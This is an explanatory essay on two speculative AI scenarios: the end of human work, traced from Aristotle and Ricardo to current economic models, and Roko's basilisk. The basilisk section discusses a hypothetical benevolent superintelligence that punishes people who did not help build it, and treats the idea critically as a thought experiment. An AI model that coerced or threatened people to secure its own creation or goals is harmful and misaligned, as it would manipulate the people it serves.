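# The end of human work and the AI that punishes non-helpers: where the two scenarios came from and how plausible they are

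## What the two scenarios claim

Two speculative scenarios recur in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). In the first, known as the end of work, machines come to do nearly everything that people now do for pay, and the economy stops needing most human labour. In the second, known as Roko's basilisk, an enormously powerful future AI punishes the people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. The second scenario is named after Roko, a user of the community blog LessWrong who posted the argument there in July 2010, and the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

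People take the end of human work much more seriously than Roko's basilisk. Economists publish formal models of it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, lists "human economic obsolescence" among the concerns behind its call for a prohibition. Roko's basilisk has few defenders, and Roko meant it as a reason not to build a certain kind of AI. Both scenarios depend on machines that nobody has built yet, and people who argue about either one tend to switch between a weak version and a strong one.

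### Four claims about work

People who warn that AI will take the jobs may mean any of four things. The mildest is that some trades will vanish. This only requires a machine to do one job more cheaply than the people who do it now, and everyone who loses that job may find another within weeks. The second is that unemployment will rise for a time, which requires machines to displace workers faster than other employers hire them. The third is that unemployment will stay high for good, which also requires the usual sources of new jobs to fall short. Those sources are lower prices, higher demand, new investment and new kinds of work, and economists call the claim that they make up for the lost jobs compensation theory.

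The most radical claim, and the only one that amounts to the end of work, is that human labour loses nearly all its economic value. For that to happen, machines must be able to do practically every task, including any new tasks people might otherwise move into, and be cheap and plentiful enough that employers rarely need a person. Although the disappearance of hand typesetters is good evidence that machines can end a trade, it is very weak evidence that they can end employment.

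Technological unemployment means roughly the loss of work to machines or methods that need less labour, but economists have not always defined it carefully either. For *What is Technological Unemployment?*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) studied all 153 articles in twelve major journals that mention the term. Most of the definitions they found were brief and imprecise.

People can agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether machines cause unemployment, because they define technological unemployment differently. Suppose a new machine puts 1,000 weavers out of work, 900 of them have other jobs a year later, and the national unemployment rate never moves. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* applies the term to particular types of worker whose skills become redundant, so by that definition the machine caused technological unemployment. A 2002 article by the economist Postel-Vinay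 treats it as an effect on the overall level of unemployment, so by that definition the machine did not cause it. Küsters and Schneider point out that duration causes the same problem. If unemployment rises and later falls back, a researcher could use that to confirm or refute the claim, depending on whether the definition requires the loss to last.

To fix this, they attach a scale and a duration to the term. "Occupational" technological unemployment affects workers in one trade, while "aggregate" technological unemployment raises the overall rate. It is "permanent" when total demand for labour falls and nothing offsets the fall, which few of the scholars they read had claimed would happen. They also distinguish technological unemployment from a "post-work world", where people work less because technology has made them rich enough to stop. The distinction relies on the International Labour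 Organization's definition of unemployment, which covers only people who are looking for work. Under that definition, there might be no unemployment if machines did everything and everyone lived comfortably on a universal income.

So it is better to state the radical claim in terms of labour's value. That could mean either labour's share of national income or the wages workers earn, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If machines raise output to 10,000 and the same workers receive 80, total wages rise by a third while labour's share drops from 60% to 0.8%. Milder versions of this may be possible today. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages while further reducing labour's share, though it might also widen inequality.

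Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes the pattern to its limit. The model assumes that computers become able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without bound. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, but wages do not, because computing power always has other uses and a worker who does a task frees up the computing power it would have needed. Average wages end up higher than before. This last result assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo grants that the proof no longer holds if land and energy are scarce too, as they are today, but expects AI to expand the supply of both.

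In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, wages collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it. If there is no maximum and enough hard tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. Wages would also keep growing, even when machines could do everything, if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds that total labour income can collapse even if pay holds up in the jobs people still do, because so few of those jobs remain.

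"Labour loses its value" could therefore describe a society of well-paid people whose work hardly affects output, or one in which wages no longer buy food. Neither case implies that the people themselves are worth less. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls it a mistake to equate human worth with market demand for labour.

### The AI that punishes

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligence with good intentions might punish people who knew of it and did not do all they could to help create it. It would want to have existed as early as possible, since it could then have prevented more harm. If people foresaw the punishment before the superintelligence existed, they might help create it sooner. The superintelligence might therefore carry out the punishment, which would put anyone who understands the argument at risk.

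The AI in question is otherwise benevolent, which makes its punishments puzzling, because a sadistic machine would need no argument to hurt people. According to LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk*, Roko was attacking a specific proposal for making AI good, called coherent extrapolated volition. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Roko described the targets as potential donors who knew about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. He conceded that punishing them would be unjust, and concluded that nobody should build an AI of this type.

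A good deal has to be true at once for the threat to be real:

- Somebody builds a superintelligence.
- Its version of benevolence allows torture as a means to a good end.
- It follows through once it exists, although the punishment can no longer change what anyone did. Under causal decision theory, the rule that one should choose only by what one's act will cause, this would be pure waste.
- People living earlier can predict its conduct in enough detail that their choices really depend on what it will do.
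- Those people would give in to such a threat.
- They are still alive to suffer the punishment, or the machine can recreate them in a way that counts as the same person.

The basilisk's threat fails if any one of its six conditions fails. The end of work, by contrast, would affect a great many people even if machines learned to do only half of all jobs and then stalled. If each of the basilisk's six conditions has an even chance of holding, assuming that the ones before it hold, the chance of all six is 1 in 64. An even chance is generous for some of them. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that nobody on Earth has the knowledge needed to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even by trying.

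In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in almost every field, including social skills and scientific creativity. This excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than one person at many others, such as holding a conversation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it almost the same way, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither definition includes the AI's goals, so the benevolence in Roko's scenario is an extra assumption. The end of work does not require superintelligence, because a machine only as good as the average accountant can replace the average accountant if it costs less.

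### Why small probabilities get attention

A very unlikely scenario can still seem worth worrying about, usually because of expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers mostly use expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also defines as a probability-weighted average, where utility measures how far one outcome is preferable to another.

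A householder with a 1 in 100 chance of losing £10,000 this year has an expected loss of £100, so by that measure insurance at £80 is a good buy. A one in a billion chance of losing something worth £10 trillion gives an expected loss of £10,000, a hundred times as much, although the event will almost certainly never happen. If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is also infinite at any probability above zero, so it outweighs every ordinary concern.

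People take the basilisk seriously in large part because of this arithmetic, since a terrible enough punishment seems to make up for any amount of implausibility. One reason to distrust the arithmetic is that nobody can tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance by thinking hard, and the answer changes a thousandfold between them. Another is that the expected utility rule is disputed when the stakes have no limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion article on rivals to expected utility, counts infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the rule.

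The end of work would merit attention even without extraordinary stakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate by Barnett that wages have roughly a 33% chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. Those figures are only as reliable as the economic models behind them, but people ordinarily plan for risks this likely.

### Thought experiments, stories and forecasts

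A thought experiment is an imagined case used to examine an idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) notes that few people object to such cases as illustrations, but that using them to investigate reality is controversial. Roko's post is a thought experiment about whether a particular set of goals, combined with a particular theory of choice, leads to a horrible outcome. It could show that they do even if nobody ever built the machine. A story, by contrast, has to hold a reader's attention, and its writer need not believe that any of it will happen.

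A forecast commits its author to a claim about the future, ideally with a date and reasons that others can check. Bostrom argued, based partly on a calculation about hardware, that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He put the human brain's capacity at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, compared this with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12, and extrapolated from how quickly processor speeds were doubling. He estimated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The hardware did arrive on that schedule, and the period he gave for superhuman AI ends in about 2033.

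Economic models fall between these categories because they work out what would follow if certain premises held. Korinek and Suh simulate economies that reach full automation in 5 years and in 20. Those dates are assumptions taken from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the model calculates the resulting path of wages and output. Specialists sometimes disagree about how to classify a scenario. The subtitle of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes it as a "falsifiable forecast", while Restrepo lists it under "world-building exercises".

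### Where people disagree

Both scenarios compete for attention with near-term harms, the damage that today's AI systems do or can soon do. For example, a chatbot gives a sick person dangerous medical advice, or a fraudster uses a cloned voice to convince a parent that their child urgently needs money. Job losses in a particular trade also count, so the mildest of the four claims about work describes a near-term harm.

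The most basic disagreement is about whether each scenario's mechanism works. For the end of work, the question is whether new tasks for people will keep appearing faster than machines can learn them. For the basilisk, it is whether a threat can have any force before the AI making it exists. Even if a mechanism works in principle, the scenario may be unlikely because its premises may be false.

People also disagree about whether the scenarios' origins count against them. The ideas of machines leaving workers idle and an all-knowing judge punishing sinners are both much older than computers, and some critics think this is a reason to doubt the modern versions. Strictly speaking, an idea's origin has no bearing on whether it is true, but it can explain why the idea feels more plausible than the evidence warrants, which is a good reason to look at the evidence again.

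Finally, some people think that discussing these scenarios is itself harmful. One concern is information hazards, meaning information that can hurt the people who learn it or others as it spreads. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post partly for this reason, after Roko mentioned that the idea had given someone terrible nightmares, and LessWrong acknowledges that the ban only made the post famous. Another concern is that talk of speculative AI catastrophes draws attention and resources away from near-term harms. This distraction argument applies to the end of work as much as to the basilisk, and it could be right even if both scenarios are sound.

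## The case that machines could end the need for human work

The argument that machines could end the need for human work predates the computer by more than two thousand years. In its simplest form, the argument is that employers need people only because tools cannot work by themselves, so employers with self-working tools would need nobody. It is harder to explain why this would hold across a whole economy, where people who lose one job can look for another and cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend elsewhere. Since the 1820s, economists and engineers have proposed several quite different explanations. Some dreaded the result, others wanted it to come sooner, and a few were defending a much milder claim than the end of work.

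### Aristotle's shuttle and Ricardo's machine

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle imagines tools that obey or anticipate orders, like the moving statues that legend credited to the craftsman Daedalus. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre by themselves, he writes, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

Aristotle is explaining what a slave is, though the passage is easy to read as a prophecy of automation. He has just described the slave as a living tool, and he uses the imaginary shuttle to show why a household needs living tools as well as lifeless ones. In the next two parts of the book he argues that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is good for them. Nothing in the passage suggests that he expected anyone to build such a shuttle, or that he hoped for it or feared it. A few lines later he adds that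 shuttles are for making things, whereas a slave helps his master to live. By that distinction an automatic loom would replace the weaver but not the house slave, which seems inconsistent with what he had just written.

The English economist David Ricardo supplied an economic mechanism in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He begins the chapter by retracting his earlier opinion, an early version of compensation theory, that labour-saving machines were good for everyone, apart from the inconvenience of moving workers and capital from one trade to another. He had reasoned that if better machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings while demand only doubled, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its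 owner would want to use it to make something else. He had been confident that somebody would buy the new product, because Adam Smith had observed that people's desire for furniture, clothes and ornaments has no certain limit.

Ricardo decided that he had been wrong to assume that whatever raised a country's net income would also raise its gross income. Net income is the part that landlords and capitalists live on, and gross income is everything the country produces, including what feeds the workers.

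His counterexample is a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities. The capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is fixed capital (buildings and tools) and £13,000 is circulating capital (the food and goods that support his workers). Over a year the workers produce food and goods worth £15,000. The capitalist uses £13,000 of this to replace his circulating capital and spends the other £2,000, a 10% profit on his total capital, on himself.

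The next year he has half his workers build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, but the other half produce only £7,500 worth of food and goods. The machine is also worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the food and goods, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers in the third year.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
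| Food and goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

His capital is still worth £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 for wages. But if a worker costs £10 a year, he now employs 550 people instead of 1,300. He has no reason to mind, because his profit is the same and may buy more if the machine has made goods cheaper.

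The example works because its employers pay wages out of a stock of goods set aside in advance, and labour used to build the machine does not refill that stock. Ricardo expected the workers to end up in "distress and poverty", and he wrote that their hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo also qualified his argument. Inventions usually come gradually, he pointed out, and investors tend to pay for them out of new savings rather than the money they already spend on wages. Cheaper goods make it easier for capitalists to save, and they would eventually use those savings to employ people again. He opposed any attempt to discourage machines, because capital would then go abroad and create no jobs at home. However, he thought demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital, since rising food prices push up wages and make machines more attractive. Ricardo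 showed that compensation for lost jobs is not automatic and may come late, but he did not argue that it would never come.

### Wealth without working hours

Marx went much further in *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, which were later published as the *Grundrisse*. He thought that industry divides work into operations that become more and more mechanical until a machine can do them. By that stage the worker stands beside the production process as a "watchman and regulator", and most of what the factory produces is due to science and machinery.

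In the economy Marx describes, the exchange value of a good depends on the labour time needed to make it. Once output depends little on the hours people work, labour time no longer measures wealth, and he concludes that production based on exchange value breaks down. He calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it constantly reduces the labour needed to make things while still treating labour as the only source of wealth.

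Suppose a labourer works 12 hours a day and produces enough in the first six to cover their upkeep. Marx calls these six hours necessary labour and the other six, which go to the employer, surplus labour. If a machine doubles the labourer's output, three hours cover the upkeep. The labourer could then go home three hours earlier and everyone would be as well off as before. Instead, the employer keeps the 12-hour day, and surplus labour rises from six hours to nine. Marx therefore thought that the most advanced machinery made people work longer than they had with the crudest tools.

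He hated this but welcomed what he thought it made possible. In his view, capitalists were unintentionally reducing the labour that society needs to a minimum, and if the workers took over their own surplus labour, the time saved would become free time. This "disposable time" would then be the measure of wealth. He quotes approvingly an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day instead of 12. That is still a working day, and Marx rejected the French socialist Charles Fourier's idea that labour could become play. His forecast was about what makes a society rich, and it allows for a good deal of work. It may not have been his settled view. *Marx against Marx*, a critical study of the passage, describes it as mainly about fixed capital and badly out of step with the rest of his thought.

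John Maynard Keynes expected a similar outcome without a revolution. His *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) appeared in the first year of the Great Depression and argued that its readers' pessimism was mistaken. It made famous the phrase "technological unemployment", which Keynes defined as unemployment that arises because people discover ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Such unemployment ends when the new uses catch up. Keynes expected that they would, and called the problem a "temporary phase of maladjustment".

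His long-run argument rests on compound growth. Capital that increases by 2% a year grows about sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1% a year. He suggested that within his own lifetime people might be able to do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort. He predicted that the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, by about 2030. Even an eightfold rise requires growth of only 2.1% a year.

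Getting richer would not by itself make people stop working, since they might want more. Ricardo's old opinion had relied on people wanting more, but Keynes disagreed. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel because they want to be above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, but he thought absolute needs would soon be so well met that people would prefer to spend their energy on something other than earning. If he was wrong, eightfold growth could leave everyone working as much as before.

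Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week, the best-known idea in the essay, mainly for the workers' peace of mind, not as an estimate of how much work the economy would still need. He believed that people would need some work to be content for ages to come, so they should share what was left as widely as possible, perhaps in three-hour shifts. He wrote that this "may put off the problem for a great while", meaning the problem of what to do with oneself. Keynes welcomed the end of economic necessity and looked forward to people regarding the love of money as a disorder. But he thought of the adjustment "with dread", and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown among people whom evolution and custom had trained to strive.

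He assumed in his prediction that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. He also said the pace would depend partly on a willingness to leave scientific matters to science.

### Machines that replace judgment

Marx and Keynes both described machinery that still needed people to run it. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought engineers were about to remove that need. In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he argued that the first industrial revolution had replaced people and animals as sources of power so thoroughly that a labourer's physical strength alone was no longer worth paying for. He expected the second to replace low-level judgment.

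In the automatic factory he described, photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments act as sense organs and send their readings to a computer. The computer follows instructions on a tape and controls motors and valves. The instruments measure the results and feed them back so that the system can correct itself, much as a governor keeps a steam engine from running too fast. In the car factory he imagined, a drill finds its place on the frame by detecting spots of paint. He estimated that a computer good enough to control a factory would cost a few thousand dollars once manufacturers made them in reasonable numbers. Writing the tape would take a highly skilled specialist, but a company would pay for that once and spread the cost over an enormous output.

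He expected clerks to lose work along with factory hands, because a computer can keep accounts as easily as it can control an assembly line. He thought corner groceries and local garages were safe because they were too small to pay for the equipment or their work varied too much. The weather and the ground they had to cover also gave farm labourers some protection. He thought the new tools would take 10 to 20 years to become established, or less than five if a major war created a labour shortage.

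Wiener argued that wages would suffer because an automatic machine, whatever feelings it may or may not have, is economically equivalent to a slave, and people who compete with slaves have to accept the terms on which slaves work. He had made the same comparison in the 1940s, in a text that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints. There he stressed the word "competition" and noted that mechanical slaves at least avoid the cruelty of real slavery. Aristotle had thought self-moving tools would make slaves unnecessary, but Wiener saw the tools themselves as slaves that free workers would have to underbid.

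This frightened Wiener. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, his warning to the head of the American car workers' union, predicted a "factory without employees" and unemployment that could "only be disastrous" under the industrial system of the day. In the book he wrote that this unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He mostly feared the transition. In the long run, he thought the end of repetitive factory work might be good and give people the leisure to develop, provided that industrialists did not take a quick profit and leave the public to deal with the damage. He was somewhat less gloomy in the revised edition because he had since met business managers who seemed aware of the danger.

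In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics, activists and writers, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's term for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee (1964) believed that cybernation would make output almost unlimited while needing less and less labour.

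Wiener had explained why wages would fall, while the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution concentrated on spending. Most people depend on a job for the money they spend. When machines displace them, they fall back on small welfare payments and buy less. Companies then produce less than they could and lay off other workers, who also buy less. The country can therefore have idle factories and poor people who need what those factories could make. The committee thought the main economic problem was no longer producing enough goods but distributing them.

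The memorandum's evidence was a set of recent American figures:

- Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, which was faster than the historical average.
- Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s so far, and stood at about 15% among teenagers and 30% among black teenagers.
- Official statistics counted four million people as unemployed, but the authors thought more than eight million wanted jobs, because many had given up looking.
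- Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 through its own efforts.
- A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the annual wages of the worker it replaced.

These figures fit the theory, but an ordinary shortage of demand could also explain most of them. Productivity tends to jump when an economy comes out of a recession, as the American economy did in 1961, so three good years were weak evidence of a new era. The machine prices are better evidence, because an employer who can recover the cost of a machine in four months has a strong reason to buy it.

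Michael Harrington (1965), a socialist writer who had signed the memorandum, used similar statistics and called the new machines the American statues of Daedalus. He reported that 10 men in 1964 could produce as many engine blocks as 400 men had in 1954, a fortyfold change in one operation. For the whole private economy, he reported that annual productivity growth rose from 2% before 1947 to 3.6% in the early 1960s. That is a large increase, but even at 3.6% a year, a worker's hourly output would take about 20 years to double.

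Unlike Wiener, the committee welcomed the machines without much reservation. It rejected proposals to slow them down and urged the government to plan for more of them. It argued that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, so every individual and family should receive an adequate income as a right. People could then choose activities that no employer had ever found profitable, and the committee had particular hopes for teaching and learning.

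In the early 1980s the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Tractors and other machines had first reduced the use of horses on farms and then almost ended it, and he expected computers and robots to do the same to human labour. The displaced horses were not needed in the tractor industry either. The comparison is also a reply to the idea that workers can keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. Feeding horses less might have delayed the switch to tractors, but only for a while, because tractors kept improving and a horse can't live without some minimum amount of food.

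Before Leontief compared workers to displaced horses, Ricardo had used horses as an example of what could displace workers. He imagined a farmer with 100 men who finds he could produce more by giving the food of 50 of them to horses. The farmer makes the switch, and the men lose unless the farm's income grows enough to support them as well as the horses.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own machines and vote for laws that tax or regulate them, so they can claim a share of the gains. Leontief recognised this and, like the 1964 memorandum, considered the distribution of income the real problem. He feared mass unemployment if institutions stayed as they were, and recommended shorter working hours and new ways of providing people with an income. The comparison with horses holds up well as an argument that wages could fall below the cost of living, but it needs the extra premise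 that machines will eventually outdo people at every kind of work, as tractors outdid horses at nearly everything farmers used horses for.

### The case as an economic model

Economists have recently worked out what would follow from that premise. Korinek and Suh break work into elementary tasks, which are much smaller than jobs. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, making slides and reading students' expressions. In their model, machines need more computing power for some tasks than for others. Machines can do any task below a certain threshold of computing power as well as people can, but only people can do the rest. The threshold rises as computers improve.

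Breaking work up this finely gives them an answer to the most common objection, that technology always creates new jobs. They agree that new jobs appear, but argue that these are mostly new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for chatbots was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If machines can do every elementary task, they can do any job made up of those tasks. The argument depends on the assumption that the list of elementary tasks never changes.

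The model also assumes that tasks complement each other, so that extra work on one task adds little to output if the others lag behind. A restaurant with more cooks and no more waiters serves few extra meals. For a moderate degree of complementarity, the model's formulas become simple enough to work by hand. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (the machines) and *L* the amount of labour. While labour is scarce,

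output = 1 / (*a*² / *K* + (1 − *a*)² / *L*)

wage = (output × (1 − *a*) / *L*)²

Now take an economy with one unit of capital and one unit of labour. If machines can do 30% of tasks, then *a*² is 0.09 and (1 − *a*)² is 0.49. They add up to 0.58, so output is 1 / 0.58, or 1.72. The wage is 1.72 × 0.7, squared, or 1.46. Other values of *a* give the following results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Earnings of machines |
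|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and total output rises so much that wages rise too. Once about 30% of tasks are automated, wages start to fall because the same number of workers are crowding into fewer tasks. At 50%, there are no longer enough human-only tasks to keep everyone busy. With any further automation, some people have to work alongside machines on tasks that either can do, and employers will not pay them more than a machine costs. That sets the wage for everyone, including people doing tasks that no machine can do.

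In this model, wages collapse when machines can do half the tasks, even though people are still indispensable for the other half. The threshold is *K* / (*K* + *L*), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, so an economy with 10 times as much capital as labour does not reach it until machines can do 10 tasks in 11. Korinek and Suh also simulate that economy with tasks that complement each other more strongly. Wages climb to nearly seven times their original level, peaking when machines can do about 83% of tasks, so workers would have decades of good evidence that automation raises pay. Wages then fall by about 85%, back to where they started, while output ends up 11 times higher.

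The past two centuries are consistent with a model in which wages rise for a long time and then collapse, so pessimists can use this model to answer people who point to history. But the same period is also consistent with a model in which wages keep rising, so this answer doesn't show that a collapse is coming.

Over time, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Automation lowers wages once it has gone far enough, while investment raises them by making labour scarcer relative to capital. In the simulation where automation continues at its traditional pace, investment keeps up, and wages and output both grow indefinitely. In a second, where machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation arrives, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In a third, a sudden burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a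 long tail of difficult tasks remains. Investment catches up, and wages begin to recover after about nine years.

Limited natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. Korinek and Suh add a resource with a fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model and assign it a tenth of national income. Even at the traditional pace of automation, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25, because the fixed supply holds back the investment that would have protected wages. They do not conclude that automation should stop. They find that slowing it could bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

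### Pay capped by the cost of computing

In Restrepo's model, computers can do any valuable work given enough computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and work that seems to depend on a human touch. Restrepo asks the reader to imagine an AI therapist as skilled as the world's best, available at any hour and never tired. It might need a huge amount of compute, but would anyone insist on a human instead? In the model, a preference for people only makes their work expensive to replace.

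The central distinction is between bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can keep growing only if more and more bottleneck work gets done. Restrepo's examples include growing food, producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Such work might include literature, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. As compute expands, computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

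Restrepo reconciles this with another of Ricardo's ideas, the principle of comparative advantage. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well. The same reasoning suggests that people could always specialise in something and leave the rest to computers. But Restrepo argues that the number of people stays roughly fixed while compute keeps growing. If a bottleneck task were reserved for people, it would fall further behind everything else and hold back the whole economy. Using computers for it would then be worthwhile, however inefficient they were. People could still do useful work in such an economy, but their labour would not be guaranteed to stay scarce.

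Workers' pay then depends on how much compute they save. Suppose that replacing an hour of a plumber's work takes 10 units of compute, and that each unit could otherwise produce $3 worth of goods. An hour of the plumber's work frees up enough compute to produce $30 worth of goods, so the plumber earns $30. Customers would switch to machines if the plumber charged $40, and somebody would offer more if the plumber charged only $20. If the economy has a thousand times as much compute, the plumber still earns $30, since each unit still produces $3 worth of goods.

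Better software could change that, depending on which work it improves. If engineers halved the compute needed for plumbing but not for other work, the plumber's pay would fall by about half. If they halved it for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and the plumber would still earn about $30.

Fortune (2026) reported the idea that much work might never be automated, under the heading that most jobs are not important enough to replace. In Restrepo's model, supplementary work stays with people because it pays less than the compute needed to replace it would cost. Enough people are already willing to do it, and the computers have better uses. Workers in these jobs would keep them but could not expect their wages to rise.

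Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before, which seems to contradict the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Much of the disagreement comes from their different baselines. Restrepo compares the final wage with wages in an economy that has no compute. In the worked example above, the wage under full automation is also no lower than it was with no automation. It has collapsed only relative to the peak along the way, though people working around the time of that peak would still feel the fall.

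The effect on workers depends on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout, although workers in some trades are worse off for a while. If know-how is the limit and compute is plentiful, a trade can suddenly lose its wage premium when somebody works out how to automate its last remaining task. Restrepo calls this path jagged and risky, and thinks it could increase inequality sharply.

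The assumption about compute is demanding. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second, and uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 for one human brain. Even at the low end of that range, eight billion brains can perform 8 × 10^24, several thousand times the computers' capacity. On those figures, human labour would still be a large part of the economy's total computing capacity. Restrepo expects compute to keep growing as it has in the past, and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, which would make the brains' share negligible.

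Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, neither fully welcomes this economy nor warns against it. Society gets richer overall, but most income goes to the owners of compute, so he discusses paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. He is less sure what to do about the loss of purpose. Part of the satisfaction of a job is knowing that other people depend on it. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the economy he describes, living standards would barely change if everyone stayed at home.

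## Fiction about a world without work

Economists who model the end of work mostly ask what happens to wages and who gets the income. Fiction writers have often assumed some answer to that and asked what people would do all day, whether they could still run their own society, and what would happen if the machines turned against them. A story is not evidence that its premise will come true, but a novelist has to decide who owns the machines and how laid-off workers spend their days, and those decisions tend to reveal why the novelist thinks people work.

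### Loss of income

In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes up in the year 2000. Mother Jones describes a country where government and corporations have merged and everyone has to join an "industrial army", though they can retire at 45. The nation owns the machines and separates income from work by giving every citizen the same yearly credit, whatever their job. People still have to work because the machines save labour without replacing it. Bellamy assumes people will work hard for honour, as soldiers do. The state fills unpopular jobs by shortening their hours until enough people volunteer.

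In "The Soul of Man under Socialism" (1891), Oscar Wilde imagines a man who owns a machine that does the work of 500. The 500 lose their jobs, go hungry and start to steal, while the owner collects 500 times what he ought to have. Wilde's remedy is common ownership of machines, which would then stoke steamers, clean streets and run messages on wet days. He agrees with the ancient Greeks that civilisation needs slaves, but concludes that the slaves should be machines. Aristotle had a similar thought about self-moving tools, but used it to explain why households needed human slaves. Wilde sees nothing dignified in sweeping a slushy street for eight hours, and expects people freed from such work to make beautiful things or enjoy their leisure.

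Marshall Brain's story *Manna* (2003) starts in a fast-food restaurant, where software replaces the middle managers, repeatedly telling staff to work faster and firing the slow ones. Later, robots replace the staff as well. Brain then describes two societies with much the same technology. In America, the owners keep the gains and house the unemployed in cheap government dormitories. In a community in Australia, everyone holds a share in the robots and lives well. The outcomes differ almost entirely because of who owns the machines, and Leontief and the 1964 committee on the Triple Revolution also thought ownership was the problem.

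### Loss of purpose

In Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, the unemployed characters have an income but are miserable anyway. Vonnegut worked in public relations for General Electric from 1947 to 1950, and according to Standish, who interviewed him for *Playboy* in 1973, the book grew out of his reaction to the cheerful plans of the company's scientists. Kindley (2015), in *Electric Literature*, quotes what Vonnegut told *Playboy* about a computer-operated milling machine that cut rotors for jet engines. Vonnegut thought the machine made perfect sense, but he was sorry for the people who got their dignity from the jobs it would take.

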